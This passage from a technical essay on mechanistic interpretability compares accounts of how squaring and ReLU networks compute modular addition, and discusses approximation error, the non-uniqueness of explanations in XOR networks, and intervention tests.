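and likewise for b. Squaring multiplies the small wave by the main one and produces new waves. The six phase pairs cancel most of these, but two survive, and the logits become exactly

3 · [cos(w(a+b−c)) + ε cos(w(a+c)) + ε cos(w(a−2b−c))].

For example, when p = 5, k = 1, a = 3, b = 4 and ε = 0.1, the logit of the right answer rises from 3 to 3.057.

With ε = 0.1, the main cosine still explains 99% of the variance in each neuron's input weights. Every neuron has the right main frequency, the phase condition holds exactly, and the activation is a perfect square. Yet the effect on the answers ranges from none to severe:

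| Squaring network, p = 113 | Correct with pure cosines | Correct with the small wave added |
|---|---|---|
| One frequency, 6 neurons | 100% | about 25% |
| All 56 frequencies, 336 neurons | 100% | 100% |

With one frequency, the right answer's lead over its neighbours is so small that the extra waves usually move the peak to a different candidate. With all 56 frequencies, the extra waves add up to false peaks at c = −a and c = a − 2b, each a tenth as high as the main peak. The right answer still scores highest on every pair, but the extra waves reduce its smallest lead from 169.5 to 135.6.

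An exact formula for hand-written weights therefore doesn't exactly describe a trained squaring network, because trained weights only approximate the ideal ones. Gromov's trained networks are probably more like the second row, with correct answers but logits that are only close to the formula. More neurons with more varied phases could also cancel the two extra waves, but we would have to check this in the trained weights.

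### Several accounts can fit one network

An account that fits a network well may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on XOR, a function that is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The networks were small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, contained 85 sub-networks that compute XOR by themselves. The neurons of each sub-network could be read as logic gates in 536 consistent ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.

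They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent each algorithm's internal variables. To test a match, they made the same change to the variable and the neurons, then compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 possible placements between them, and preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

The median number of logic-gate explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It fell as the network had to compute more functions at once, at least up to four functions.

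The drop with more functions suggests that modular addition is less vulnerable to the problem. XOR has only four input combinations and one output, whereas an account of the logits for addition modulo 59 has to match 205,379 numbers. That rules out far more alternatives than matching the 3,481 answers would. But more data doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* begins with a dispute about the group networks discussed earlier. Chughtai and colleagues proposed one mechanism and Stander and colleagues proposed another, and both seemed valid but contradicted each other.

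Two different accounts don't always conflict. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simpler causal model whose outputs stay within a stated error of the network's. Under this definition, a network always has more than one interpretation, because we can choose different levels of detail. At one extreme, the network is a trivial interpretation of itself.

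The integral and coset interpretations describe largely the same waves in different terms, so both can be correct. The clock and pizza formulas conflict when we apply them to the same logits, but we can use the logits to decide between them.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if we only want to predict or control a network. Physicists, for instance, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that a network contains a unique idealised explanation of its own behaviour, made up of its internal computations. In their view, an account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the outputs is not enough.

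The clock formula is the better account of the ReLU network if we care only about outputs, because it fits the logits better. But it doesn't describe how the neurons produce those logits. The integral describes the neurons well, so it is the better account if we care about the steps in between, even though it leads to the pizza formula, which fits the logits less well.

Adding the second wave to the integral largely removes this conflict, because the resulting logits are close to the clock formula. The original integral was therefore not hard to vary, since one more number per frequency improves the fit considerably. There seems to be less to gain from adding more waves. Yip and colleagues also looked for phase patterns in each neuron's third- and fourth-largest waves. They report a pattern among the third-largest only at frequency 36, which is both three times 12 and twice 18, and they found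 none among the fourth-largest.

### Putting the same questions to both activations

These arguments suggest four questions to ask of any account, whatever the activation function. The table applies them to the exact six-pair network, trained squaring networks as Gromov describes them, and the trained ReLU network of Yip and colleagues.

| Question | Hand-written squaring network | Trained squaring network | Trained ReLU network |
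|---|---|---|---|
| What does the account explain? | Weights, logits and answers, all exactly | Weights approximately; answers if the network is wide | Weights and logits approximately; answers |
| Is the error smaller than the right answer's lead? | There is no error | Probably, but not reported | Yes for the measured error; not proven |
| Is the error itself explained? | There is no error | Partly, by tuned phases and noise | Partly, by balanced phases and the second wave |
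| Do interventions come out as predicted? | Yes, by calculation | Not tested | Mostly |

The answer about the ReLU network's lead covers only the main waves and relies on the simplified comparison made earlier.

In the most informative intervention on the ReLU network, Yip and colleagues calculated the logits from the absolute-value half alone, which is the same as replacing ReLU with |z|/2. They didn't present this as an intervention. According to the integral, the logits should then follow the pizza formula. They did, almost perfectly, and the clock formula fitted them less well than before. An account that only described the whole network's logits would not have predicted this change.

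Replacing ReLU with the absolute value is a weaker test, because a successful intervention is good evidence for an account only if competing accounts predict a different result. The replacement doubles the useful part of each neuron's output, so the integral predicts a lower loss, and He and colleagues did find one. But Wu and colleagues showed that a similar drop in loss seemed to support an explanation that couldn't apply to the network.

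The bare pizza formula predicts perfect accuracy, but the one-circle experiment of Zhong and colleagues contradicts this. An account that also includes the size of the error correctly predicts the many mistakes in that experiment.

A sharper test would be to remove the second wave from the trained input weights and keep ReLU. If the account is right, the logits should move from the clock formula towards the pizza formula. When a and b differ by 4, the correct answer's lead over the candidates 20 places away should fall by about two-thirds. Yip and colleagues don't report this experiment.

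Gromov didn't alter his trained networks, but his comparison of widths comes close to an intervention. His random-phase weights needed more neurons than the trained ones, so an explanation of how well the trained networks perform would have to include how their phases are arranged. The ReLU account has therefore passed more demanding tests than the squaring account, although its formula is less exact.

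An approximate account can be a full explanation of a network's answers, but it has to show that the error is smaller than the right answer's lead and predict what happens when the error exceeds that lead. The integral account comes close to this for the ReLU network, although the proof is still missing. Explaining the logits is more demanding because the second wave must be explained too. Explaining one particular set of trained weights would also require explaining why training balanced the phases, which the integral doesn't do.

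Méloux and colleagues note that stricter versions of causal abstraction require a reason for every part an explanation leaves out. Yip and colleagues propose something similar for the terms missing from their bound. For each term, they would find the worst-case limit they can prove with a given amount of computation and measure the size of the term's actual effect. This would show which omitted terms are harmless and which still need an explanation.
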